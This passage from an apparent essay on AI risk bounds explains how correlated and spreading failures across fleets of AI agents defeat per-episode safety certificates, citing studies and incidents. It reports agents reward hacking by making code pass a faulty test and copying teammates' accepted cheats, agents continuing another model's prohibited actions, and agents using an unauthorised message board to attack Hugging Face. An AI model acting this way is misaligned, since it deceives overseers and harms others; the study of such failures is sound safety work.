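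The FAA's temporary remedy prevented the trigger without fixing the flaw. Operators had to switch off the electrical power at least every 120 days to reset the counter, so an airplane that missed one reset would still stay below 248 days. Each reset took one hour and cost about $85, and the requirement covered 28 US-registered airplanes. The FAA considered the danger serious enough to skip the usual public comment period before the rule took effect. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required new software, and operators could stop the regular resets once all six generator control units on an airplane had it. By then, the requirement covered 55 US airplanes.

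Before the laboratory test, flight records would have shown no sign of danger, because the risk is zero on each of the first 247 days. A bound on the average risk per flight would not have revealed the risk on day 248 either.

### An unknown failure rate is a common cause

If copies with a shared flaw encounter its trigger at different times, their failures look independent. But the copies still share the rate at which the trigger occurs. If nobody knows this rate, uncertainty about it affects the total in the same way as a common cause.

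Ashmore and colleagues give the example of an Airbus A330 that landed in Taipei in June 2020. Its three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown. The crew lost the ground spoilers, the thrust reversers and the automatic brakes, and stopped the airplane about 30 feet (9 metres) before the end of the runway. The software had been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other known case. Before that landing, an engineer could reasonably have believed that the failure rate was zero or that it was one in several million, and either rate would have applied to every airplane with that software.

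Suppose developers are 99% confident that an AI system's risk is one in a billion per episode, but think there is a 1% chance that it is one in 10,000. The average is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶

so one in a million is a fair estimate for any single episode. Over a million episodes, the expected number of harms is therefore about 1. But this figure comes almost entirely from the 1% chance that the high rate is correct, in which case the fleet would cause about 100 harms. If the low rate is correct, there is only a 0.1% chance of any harm. The overall any-harm probability is about 1.1%, far from the 63% that we get by treating one in a million as a known, independent risk.

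| Episodes | Any harm if the rate is known to be 10⁻⁶ | Any harm if the rate is 10⁻⁹ (99%) or 10⁻⁴ (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 63.2% | 1.1% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | 10.4% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | 63.6% |

The last column stays near 1% over a wide range of episode counts. By 100,000 episodes, a system with the high rate has almost certainly caused harm, so more episodes add little until the low rate contributes noticeably.

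When all episodes share one unknown rate, using the average of the possible rates can make the calculated probability of any harm too high, but never too low. Jones and colleagues pointed out the opposite error for queries with different risks, where using the average makes the result too low. Their queries each contribute a separate risk, whereas here only one of the two possible rates is real, and it applies to every episode.

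Experience also changes the estimate quickly. After 100,000 episodes without harm, the high rate is so implausible that the estimated risk in the next episode falls from one in a million to about one in a billion. If the first episode causes harm, the high rate becomes 99.9% likely and the estimated risk rises to almost one in 10,000. One in a million is therefore correct as a marginal bound but not as a history-conditional bound, because the risk after that harm is almost 100 times higher.

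According to the NRC, engineers generally hold that nobody can quantify the probability of a design error, while risk analysts estimate it from data, models or expert judgement. The engineers are right that the flaw itself is not random, since a design error makes failure certain once the trigger occurs. The 1% in the example measures the developers' uncertainty about a fixed fact, so it is only as good as their judgement, and it does not become a frequency over a million episodes.

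A wrong world model has the same effect. Suppose a certificate limits the risk to one in a billion per episode, but there is a 1% chance that its world model is wrong in a way that makes the limit worthless. Like Bengio and colleagues' δ, this 1% counts only once towards the probability of any harm, however many episodes there are. But if the model is wrong, every episode could cause harm, so over a million episodes this 1% alone allows up to 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected harms. Doubling the fleet would double that number. A second safeguard offers no protection against this error if its developers verified it against the same world model.

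The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, in which doubt about the world model accumulates over n steps, is appropriate if the world can depart from the model in a new way at each step. If the model instead contains one fixed error or none, the probability that it is correct stays at 1 − ε however many steps the system takes. For a million steps with ε at one in a million, our confidence in the model is 37% under the first assumption and 99.9999% under the second.

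### Does AI risk compound or come only once?

LessWrong users have argued over whether the risk from a dangerous AI system grows with each use. The post *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty* imagines a system called SketchyBot that has a 5% chance of destroying the world if one copy runs for a month. The post withdraws an earlier claim that running SketchyBot for five years would therefore have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or roughly 95%, chance of destroying the world, and that a similar argument applied to many copies running in parallel. According to the post, the calculation is valid only if the 5% is purely aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance and not from our ignorance about the system (epistemic uncertainty).

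People who see the risk as one-off assume that the system's values are either safe or unsafe when developers switch it on, with a 95% chance that they are safe. They conclude that if the world still exists a month later, the values were safe, and that another decade of use or another thousand copies adds no risk. A milder version of this view comes from experience with ordinary software, where most failures happen soon after engineers deploy something new.

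Opponents reply that a system that is safe in most situations can still meet one that makes it fail. It might receive a question unlike anything in its training, its random sampling might occasionally select a harmful plan, or it might make a mistake while designing a more advanced successor. Any of these can happen in month 40 even if the first 39 months went well.

We can test both positions by splitting the 5% into a one-off part, which is settled when the system starts, and a monthly part, which is new each month.

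| One-off risk | Monthly risk | Total after one month | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 4.9% | 0.105% | 5% | 10.7% |
| 4% | 1.04% | 5% | 48.8% |
| 2.5% | 2.56% | 5% | 79.5% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 95.4% |

The five-year total is 5% if all the risk is one-off and 95% if it all recurs independently each month, as supporters of each view say. The rows in between support the concern about compounding, because even a small recurring share raises the total substantially. If four fifths of the first month's risk is one-off, the total after five years is still almost 50%. Someone who believes that the risk is mostly a single uncertainty about the system may therefore be right and still underestimate the long-run total by a factor of ten. The first month's results can't show which row is correct, because all five rows give the same 5% risk for that month.

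The revised criterion is too strict, because risk that comes from ignorance can also compound. Suppose that a system always gives the same answer to the same question, and that 1% of all possible questions make it fail. Its answers involve no chance, so we are uncertain only about which questions are dangerous. Yet someone who asks 100 unrelated questions has a 63% chance of asking at least one dangerous one, while asking the same question 100 times leaves the risk at 1%. Risk from ignorance therefore compounds only when episodes depend on different unknown facts.

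Running a system for longer can therefore affect the total risk differently from running more copies of it. If the system's values are flawed from the start, neither changes the probability of catastrophe, although more copies may make the catastrophe worse. The risk from triggers that reach every copy, such as a faulty update to a shared tool, grows with time but not with the number of copies. The risk from unusual requests by individual users grows with both. Each new model version adds a one-off risk. If a company releases ten versions, each with an independent 5% chance of having dangerous values, the chance that at least one has them is about 40%. That chance would be lower if the versions inherited their flaws from the same training method.

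A single per-episode bound doesn't show how much of the risk comes from a flaw shared across the fleet. Suppose a developer can show separately that the chance of a fixed, fleet-wide flaw is at most 0.1%, and that without such a flaw the risk in each episode is at most one in a billion. The probability of any harm over a million episodes is then at most 0.2%. With only the combined per-episode bound, which is slightly above 0.1%, the developer would have to multiply it by a million. The result is over 100%, so it places no limit on the probability of harm.

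## How often copies of an AI model fail together

Serious harms from AI are too rare for anyone to count how often they coincide. Researchers have therefore measured correlation among failures that are easier to collect, such as wrong answers, failed tasks, faulty programs and cheating. Copies of one model often fail together on the same input, and so do different models. Agents that can see each other's work may also copy each other's failures, which the beta-factor model doesn't cover.

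### Repeated runs of one model

METR, a research nonprofit, tests AI models on software tasks and records how long each task takes a human professional. It runs each model on the same task several times because a model's output is partly random. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of the sets of runs, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, this would happen in about 60% of the sets.

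Independent runs often agree when a task is clearly easy or clearly hard for a model. Six runs that each have a 95% chance of success will all succeed or all fail about 74% of the time, compared with only 3% if each has a 50% chance. The gap between 60% and 83% therefore suggests that there are many medium-length tasks that a particular model almost always completes or almost always fails.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, discusses two explanations for why runs of the same model agree. Human working time is only a rough guide to difficulty, so a model may always solve some one-hour tasks and never solve others. Or runs that METR launched together may have shared something else, such as a fault in the test infrastructure. To avoid the second problem, Zhao compared only runs from different batches, using five frontier models in an earlier release of the data. Runs of the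 same model still agreed more than they would if all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

These results are for successes and failures at tasks, and a failure usually just means that a program doesn't work. Harmful actions could be either more or less correlated than these failures.

Suppose a model fails on a given task with probability q. Two copies working separately on that task both fail with probability q². Averaged over all tasks, this equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of q between tasks. For a given average failure rate, both copies therefore fail more often when the tasks differ more in difficulty.

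Copies that receive unrelated tasks can still fail independently, as in the earlier example of a system that always fails on the same 1% of questions. METR's results therefore have little relevance to copies that serve unrelated users. They are more relevant to copies that all react to the same news story, or to an operator who hopes a second copy will catch the first one's mistakes.

### Different programmers and different models

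An operator might try to avoid shared flaws by using models from several developers. Software engineers had a similar idea in the 1970s, called N-version programming. Separate teams each write a version of the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system adopts the majority's output. One team's mistake does no damage unless another version fails on the same input.

In the 1986 experiment described earlier, Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs do not fail independently. Each of the 27 students wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs ran on a million random test cases, and a few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of their shared failures.

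In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems (software that lets a model edit and run code) and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed an entry test of 200 random cases, as many cases as the 1986 test used. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with a reference program's.

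Of the 48 programs, 27 made no errors, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. The table compares the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed with the number expected if each program had failed independently at its own rate.

| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 115 | 429 |
| 18 in Python | 24 | 419 |
| 17 in Rust | 4.9 | 419 |
| 13 in Pascal | 2.7 | 419 |

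Each of the three language groups has 419 inputs, all among the 429 in the first row, so at least 399 inputs are the same in all three languages. Failures also overlapped across agent systems. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The main cause was a single geometry mistake. Most failures concerned two of the 15 launch conditions, both of which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, this circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the programs wrongly reported that the points did not fit.

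Majority voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, Ron and colleagues found an average of 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about 0.3 inputs per million. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one unusually bad program, without which the single-program average would have been 173. Voting therefore offered little protection against the mistake that many programs shared.

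The theorists Eckhardt and Lee had explained why separately written programs fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their formula to AI models that write software and AI models that check it:

P(both fail) = (average failure rate of A) × (average failure rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each program fails on 10% of hard inputs and never on easy ones. Each then has an average failure rate of one in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together on one input in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. This can happen even if the programs share no code and don't influence each other.

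Ghanem also proposes a way to measure the effect when one model reviews another's code. Testers compare the reviewer's miss rate on flaws the other model introduced with its miss rate on flaws that someone planted independently. If the first rate is three times the second, multiplying the two models' failure rates understates the joint risk by a factor of three.

### Shared errors across AI developers

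Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The models are now old, and this measure exaggerates how many flaws they share. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads therefore make identical errors on every toss, although neither forecast is flawed.

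In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for pairs of models that chose the same wrong answer. They gave questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, five times each. Some wrong answers are likely choices for almost every model, so for each pair they used the other 36 models to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance. They then measured the remaining agreement on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum.

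The average was about 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Tieman and Markou measured this similarity on other texts, by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed two models' responses together instead of separately. Choosing models that write differently may reduce shared errors, but it did not eliminate them in this sample. Part of the excess over chance agreement may come from questions that are hard for all models, because the estimate of chance agreement uses each model's overall error rate.

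In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models make trading decisions in 64 market scenarios. They then subtracted the part of each decision that followed the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remainder was correlated between models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same developer made no significant difference. With only seven models, this is limited evidence for a general trend.

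The correlation limits how much an operator gains by adding more models. If the remaining part of each decision has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the average over N models has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half the variance.

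Ross and colleagues also simulated markets to find out when the correlation does damage. With ordinary news, prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same commentary, which falsely described the displayed value as 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error was then five to seven times its level with random traders. Each simulated market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment does not test whether a mixture of models would have done better.

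### Excess agreement depends on the baseline

Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement is considered normal. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 451 models to 11,994 harder ones. Earlier studies of such data had found strong excess agreement, using baselines built mainly on each model's overall accuracy. When Jo and colleagues also accounted for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

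This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty of a question has to be estimated from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the method classes the affected questions as hard and doesn't count the shared errors as excess agreement. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they analysed only OpenAI models, but those models began to look correlated as they added models from other developers that could answer such questions. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

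Their objection weakens claims about why models agree, including the claim that more capable models are becoming more alike. In the trading study, for example, the scenarios also varied recent price trends and analysts' views. The researchers subtracted only the response to the price gap, so two models that both reacted sensibly to a price trend would still look correlated.

The objection does not change how often the models failed together on the inputs tested. At least two of Ron and colleagues' programs failed on 429 inputs, whatever the baseline, and groups of three failed on 131 inputs per million on average. Estimating how often two safeguards will both miss an attack requires this joint failure rate, whether the attack is hard for any safeguard to catch or exploits a flaw the two share.

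The best remedy depends on why the copies fail together. Adding a model from another developer helps if the flaw is specific to the first developer's models, but not if the input is hard for all models. In that case, a different kind of check may work better. Ghanem points to formal proofs and conventional analysis tools, which can restore independence for the types of fault they cover.

### Failures that spread between agents

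In all of these studies, each model worked without seeing the others' answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could see each other's work. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Across Vaid's 17 experiments, 20,111 agents submitted work.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test, for example by having it return the wrong answer that the test required.

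Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record that contained their teammates' code and showed whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

The agents in those teams produced the record themselves, so a problem that made cheating more likely could have caused both the early cheating and the later cheating. Vaid therefore also wrote records to show the agents, varying only the number of accepted cheats. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

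| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, possibly because agents cheat more when told what the check accepts. In another experiment, Vaid told single agents that the check accepts any code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and were not told this. A failure rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore not hold after a small change in wording.

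Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. When an honest teammate warned them, 20% of agents cheated if the check had not yet accepted the cheat, and 82% cheated if it had.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, but not whether the check had accepted it. One planted agent per network cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

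How far cheating spread depended heavily on the task and the model. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any experiment. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, so the results do not show how readily agents would copy more serious violations.

### A formula for chains of failures

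Engineers model similar chains of failures in power grids as branching processes, in which each failure triggers a random number of others. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) uses the average number of outages that each outage triggers. If this average is below 1, the cascade eventually dies out.

Let R be this average for a fleet of AI agents. If N episodes each have probability p of failing without any outside influence, the expected number of first failures is Np. These trigger NpR further failures on average, which in turn trigger NpR², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

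Np × (1 + R + R² + …) = Np/(1 − R)

The total is 2Np when R is 0.5, 10Np when R is 0.9 and 100Np when R is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, and failures can spread until no agents are left to reach or someone intervenes. The formula assumes that R stays constant and that every failure reaches new agents. In a real fleet, chains of failures overlap, so the total is usually somewhat lower.

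We can estimate R roughly by multiplying the number of agents who see a failure by how much seeing it raises each one's probability of failing. In Vaid's networks, about 4.5 of an agent's six neighbours were not planted, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated at a rate 42 percentage points higher than those without one, which gives an R of about 1.9. The true value was probably lower, because many of these agents had several cheating neighbours. With the same number of neighbours, R would fall below 1 if one visible cheat raised each neighbour's probability of cheating by less than 22 percentage points.

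Chains of this kind increase the number of harms but not the probability of at least one harm, because every chain needs a first failure. That probability is still at most Np. If a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, it makes no difference whether others follow. R matters when losses add up, or when an attack succeeds only if many agents take part.

### Why a bound for one agent is not enough

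If N copies each cause harm with probability p, the expected number of harms is Np, even if a shared flaw makes the copies fail together more often. Harm that spreads from one agent to another raises the expected number. That number is still the sum of the agents' probabilities of harm, but each probability must be the one in actual operation, including harm copied from other agents. A certificate for an agent working alone limits only the probability of a first failure, before any spread.

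Suppose the certified limit is one in a million per episode, the fleet runs a million episodes, and R is 0.9. The expected number of harms can be ten, rather than the one that the certificate seems to allow. The average risk per episode is then one in 100,000, although no agent would exceed one in a million on its own.

The rate of first failures may also change when agents can see their teammates' work. In one of Vaid's experiments, only 2 of 314 agents (0.6%) cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did when it showed six honest teammates failing the faulty test. That record contained only honest code, so the agents had no cheat to copy.

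A history-conditional bound would cover spread from one agent to another if it held whatever the other agents had done, but it could be far weaker than the bound for an agent working alone. Judging by the rates measured in Vaid's experiments, it would have to be at least about 94% for the main model, compared with 7% for single agents.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast for harmful actions. They wrote 20 scenarios and tested four AI systems on them. In one version, the agent received a normal task. In another, it was told only to continue unfinished work in which a different model, modified to behave unsafely, was already planning a prohibited action. The systems carried out prohibited actions in 0–5% of the normal tasks and 40–95% of the takeovers. The takeover rates were also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than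 the rates when someone directly asked for the same harmful action. An agent's refusal of harmful requests from users is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse to continue another agent's harmful work. Wu and colleagues supplied the unsafe work themselves, so they did not observe a chain of harmful work that started and continued on its own.

Operators may not know that their agents can communicate. Wu and colleagues examined public test systems in which agents are supposed to work separately. In one of them, mini-SWE-agent, the researchers could send data from one agent's isolated environment to another's under the default settings.

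In one real incident, OpenAI agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. It is unclear how so many agents found the same board. They may have communicated through an unnoticed channel, received similar information, or found the board independently.

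### The San Francisco power cut

An outside event can also affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

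According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. According to Waymo's later filing with California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), the cars had no notable problems in the first hours. At around 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual number, responses slowed, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

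Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. The company recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the regulator's category for cars that cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it does not show how many happened because the traffic lights were out.

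People still had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars manually, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA). Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

A power cut made many Waymo cars need help from a shared group of remote staff at the same time. The cars' driving software apparently did not fail. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once (Fortune, 2025).

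Such a group can quickly become overloaded. If 800 cars each need one minute of help per hour, about 14 employees can handle the work, but if a power cut raises this to ten minutes, the fleet needs more than 130. Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of remote operators to cars.

The failures may also have spread from car to car. Some of the robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

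Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests for help, and it can now tell its cars when a region has lost power so that they ask less often. A certificate for a single car could easily have missed the problem, because one car waiting two minutes at an intersection is usually a minor nuisance and may well be the safest response to uncertainty. Many cars waiting at once can block an ambulance, so their combined harm can be much greater than the sum of the harms each would cause alone.

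## Bounds for systems that run for years or without an end date

Many AI systems have no planned end date, so a per-episode bound can't be multiplied by a fixed number of episodes. Whether such a system can avoid harm forever depends on how its hazard rate (the risk of harm in the next period, given no harm so far) changes over time.

### Constant and falling hazards

If the hazard rate never drops below some positive value h, the probability of no harm in T periods is at most (1 − h)ᵀ, by the same calculation as for independent episodes. This approaches zero as T grows, however small h is. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, a system has a 90% chance of running for 10 years without harm, a 37% chance for 100 years and a 0.7% chance for 500 years. If the hazard is 1,000 times smaller, the periods with these same probabilities are about 1,000 times longer, but harm is still certain eventually.

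Harm can become almost certain over time even if the hazard falls towards zero, because it may fall too slowly. Suppose the hazard in period t is 1/(t + 1), so it is 1/2 in the first period, 1/3 in the second and so on. The probability of no harm in T periods is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1), which equals 1/(T + 1) and approaches zero as T grows. If the hazard is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the probability is (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which stays above 1/2 however large T is.

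The difference depends on the sum of the hazards. As long as each hazard is below 1, the system has a positive chance of never causing harm if and only if that sum is finite.

- If the sum is infinite, we can use the fact that 1 − h is at most e⁻ʰ. The probability of no harm is then at most e to the power of minus the sum of the hazards so far, which approaches zero.
- If the sum is finite, the hazards from some period onwards add up to less than one half. By the union bound, a system that reaches this period has more than a 50% chance of never causing harm afterwards. It also has a positive chance of getting there, because only finitely many periods come before it and each has a hazard below 1.

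A certificate with the same positive bound for every period therefore gives no guarantee for an unlimited run, although the true hazard may be falling fast enough to leave some chance that harm never occurs.

Hazards can fall even if nobody improves the system. In the earlier example of a system with a 99% chance of a very low failure rate and a 1% chance of a much higher one, the hazard falls as harmless episodes make the high rate less plausible. It never drops below the low rate, so harm is eventually certain. If the low rate were exactly zero, the hazards would have a finite sum and the system would have a 99% chance of never causing harm. People who see the risk from an AI system as one-off implicitly assume a rate of exactly zero.

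### A schedule for an unlimited run

Suppose we want the probability of any harm, over all time, to be at most δ. One way to achieve this is to limit the risk in period t to

6δ/(π²t²)

The sum of 1/t² over all periods t = 1, 2, 3, … is π²/6, so these limits add up to exactly δ. By the union bound, the probability of any harm is at most δ, whether or not the periods are independent. The table shows the limits for δ = 0.01.

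| Period | Highest risk allowed in this period | Risk left for all later periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 164 | 0.39% |
| 10 | 1 in 16,400 | 0.058% |
| 100 | 1 in 1.64 million | 0.0060% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 164 million | 0.0006% |

In period 1,000, the schedule allows a risk of about 6 in a billion, a million times less than in period 1. Other schedules can allow more risk in that period, but at most one in 100,000 if the allowed risk never rises from one period to the next. This is because each of the first 1,000 periods then gets at least as much risk as period 1,000, and together they share at most 0.01. A schedule that halves the risk each period would be far stricter, allowing a risk of only about 10⁻³⁰³ in period 1,000.

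These limits apply to everything the fleet does in a period, so if the fleet doubles in size, the bound for each episode has to be half as large to meet the same limit. An end date makes the limits much easier to meet. With yearly periods, the schedule's limit for year 30 is one in 148,000, whereas an operator who plans to stop after 30 years could allow about one in 3,000 every year.

### Barrier certificates

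A schedule sets how small the risk must be, but engineers still need a way to prove that a system meets it. If they have a mathematical model of the system's random behaviour, they can use a stochastic barrier certificate. This is a function that assigns a non-negative number to every state of the system, with a value of at least 1 in every unsafe state. The number is roughly a cautious estimate of the probability that the system will become unsafe from that state.

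The simplest kind of certificate also requires that, from any safe state, the function's expected value after the next step is no higher than its current value. Mathematicians call a process with this property a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability of ever becoming unsafe is then at most the function's value in the starting state.

We can prove this by stopping each run when it becomes unsafe or after T steps, whichever comes first. Since the expected value never rises, the average value at the end is at most the starting value. Every run that became unsafe ends with a value of at least 1, and no run ends with a negative value, so the average is at least the probability of becoming unsafe within T steps. That probability is therefore at most the starting value. This is true for every T, so the same bound holds for an unlimited run.

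Suppose a robot has an energy reserve of 20 units. In each step, the reserve gains one unit with probability 2/3 or loses one with probability 1/3, and the robot becomes unsafe if the reserve is empty. For a reserve of r units, we can use the function 2⁻ʳ, which is 1 when the reserve is empty. A gain halves the function and a loss doubles it, so its expected value after one step is

2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1

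times its current value. It never rises on average, and the probability that the reserve ever runs out is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. This lifetime guarantee is possible because the reserve tends to grow, so the hazard falls quickly enough to have a finite sum.

Most real batteries have a maximum charge. If this one holds only 20 units, the robot wastes any energy it gains when the battery is full. The function's expected value then rises in that state, because a loss still doubles it but a gain no longer halves it, so the certificate fails. It has to fail, because the battery will eventually run out. From any charge level, 20 losses in a row would empty the battery, and the chance of such a run never falls below a fixed positive number.

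### Allowing a small rise in every step

Engineers can still certify the robot for a limited time by using a c-martingale, a function whose expected value rises by at most c per step. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Kushner (1967) and to Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012).

The probability of becoming unsafe within T steps is then at most the function's starting value plus cT. To prove this, we can add c to the function for each remaining step. Each step raises the function by at most c on average and removes one added c, so the total does not rise on average. Ville's inequality therefore applies to the total, which starts at the function's starting value plus cT.

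For the robot with a full battery of 20 units, the function's expected value rises by at most a third of 2⁻²⁰ per step, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. The certificate bounds the probability that the battery runs out at 0.03% within 1,000 steps and 32% within a million. The actual probability within a million steps is about 15%, roughly half the bound. On average, the battery runs out after 6.3 million steps.

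*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) describes a more general condition. One version lets the expected value rise by at most c times the distance between the current value and 1, so the allowed increase shrinks as the danger grows. The probability of becoming unsafe is then at most 1 − (1 − B)(1 − c)ᵀ, where B is the starting value. The table compares the three kinds of certificate for B = 0.001 and c = 10⁻⁶.

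| Steps | Expected value never rises | May rise by c per step | Allowed rise shrinks near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 100% (no guarantee) | 63.2% |
| Unlimited | 0.1% | 100% (no guarantee) | 100% (no guarantee) |

After 1,000 steps, the c-martingale bound is 0.002, with 0.001 from the starting value and 0.001 from the accumulated allowance. After a million steps, it is 1.001, which excludes nothing. Keeping the bound at 0.2% over a million steps would require a c of one in a billion. The last two columns differ in the same way as the union bound and the formula for history-conditional bounds.

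According to Chen and colleagues, researchers first used barrier certificates for unlimited periods, then extended them to limited ones because most practical systems can hardly stay safe indefinitely.

### Disturbances without a maximum size

Engineers often model random disturbances such as wind or sensor noise with a normal distribution, which has no largest possible value. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that if such a disturbance pushes the system in every step and the safe region is bounded, the system will almost surely leave the region eventually. Any valid certificate whose expected value never rises must therefore have a starting value of at least 1, so it guarantees nothing.

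The disturbances create a fixed minimum hazard. Suppose a controller returns a drone to the exact centre of its corridor before every step, and the edges are six standard deviations of the wind's effect away. The chance of leaving the corridor is about two in a billion per step. With one step per second, the drone has a 50% chance of leaving the corridor at least once within 11 years. No controller can do better for this drone, so improving the certificate wouldn't bring the bound below this risk.

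A modeller could restore the lifetime guarantee by assuming a maximum wind strength, but the guarantee would depend on the wind never exceeding that maximum. The problem is hard to notice in a short test, because a normal distribution and one cut off at six standard deviations give almost identical results for millions of steps.

Another option is to certify only that the system finishes its task before it becomes unsafe. A drone that will eventually leave its corridor may still be very likely to deliver a parcel first. Cao and colleagues compared conditions for such "reach-avoid" guarantees. One condition requires a positive probability of staying safe forever, while another requires only that the system reach its target before leaving the safe region.

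In one example, the researchers searched for polynomial functions that would certify success probabilities of 15%, 50% and 65%, using more complex polynomials for the higher targets. The search succeeded for all three targets with the second condition and for none with the first. For an AI system that works in separate episodes, this kind of certificate gives a bound per episode, so a bound for years of operation still requires adding up the per-episode bounds.

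### Recent improvements to barrier certificates

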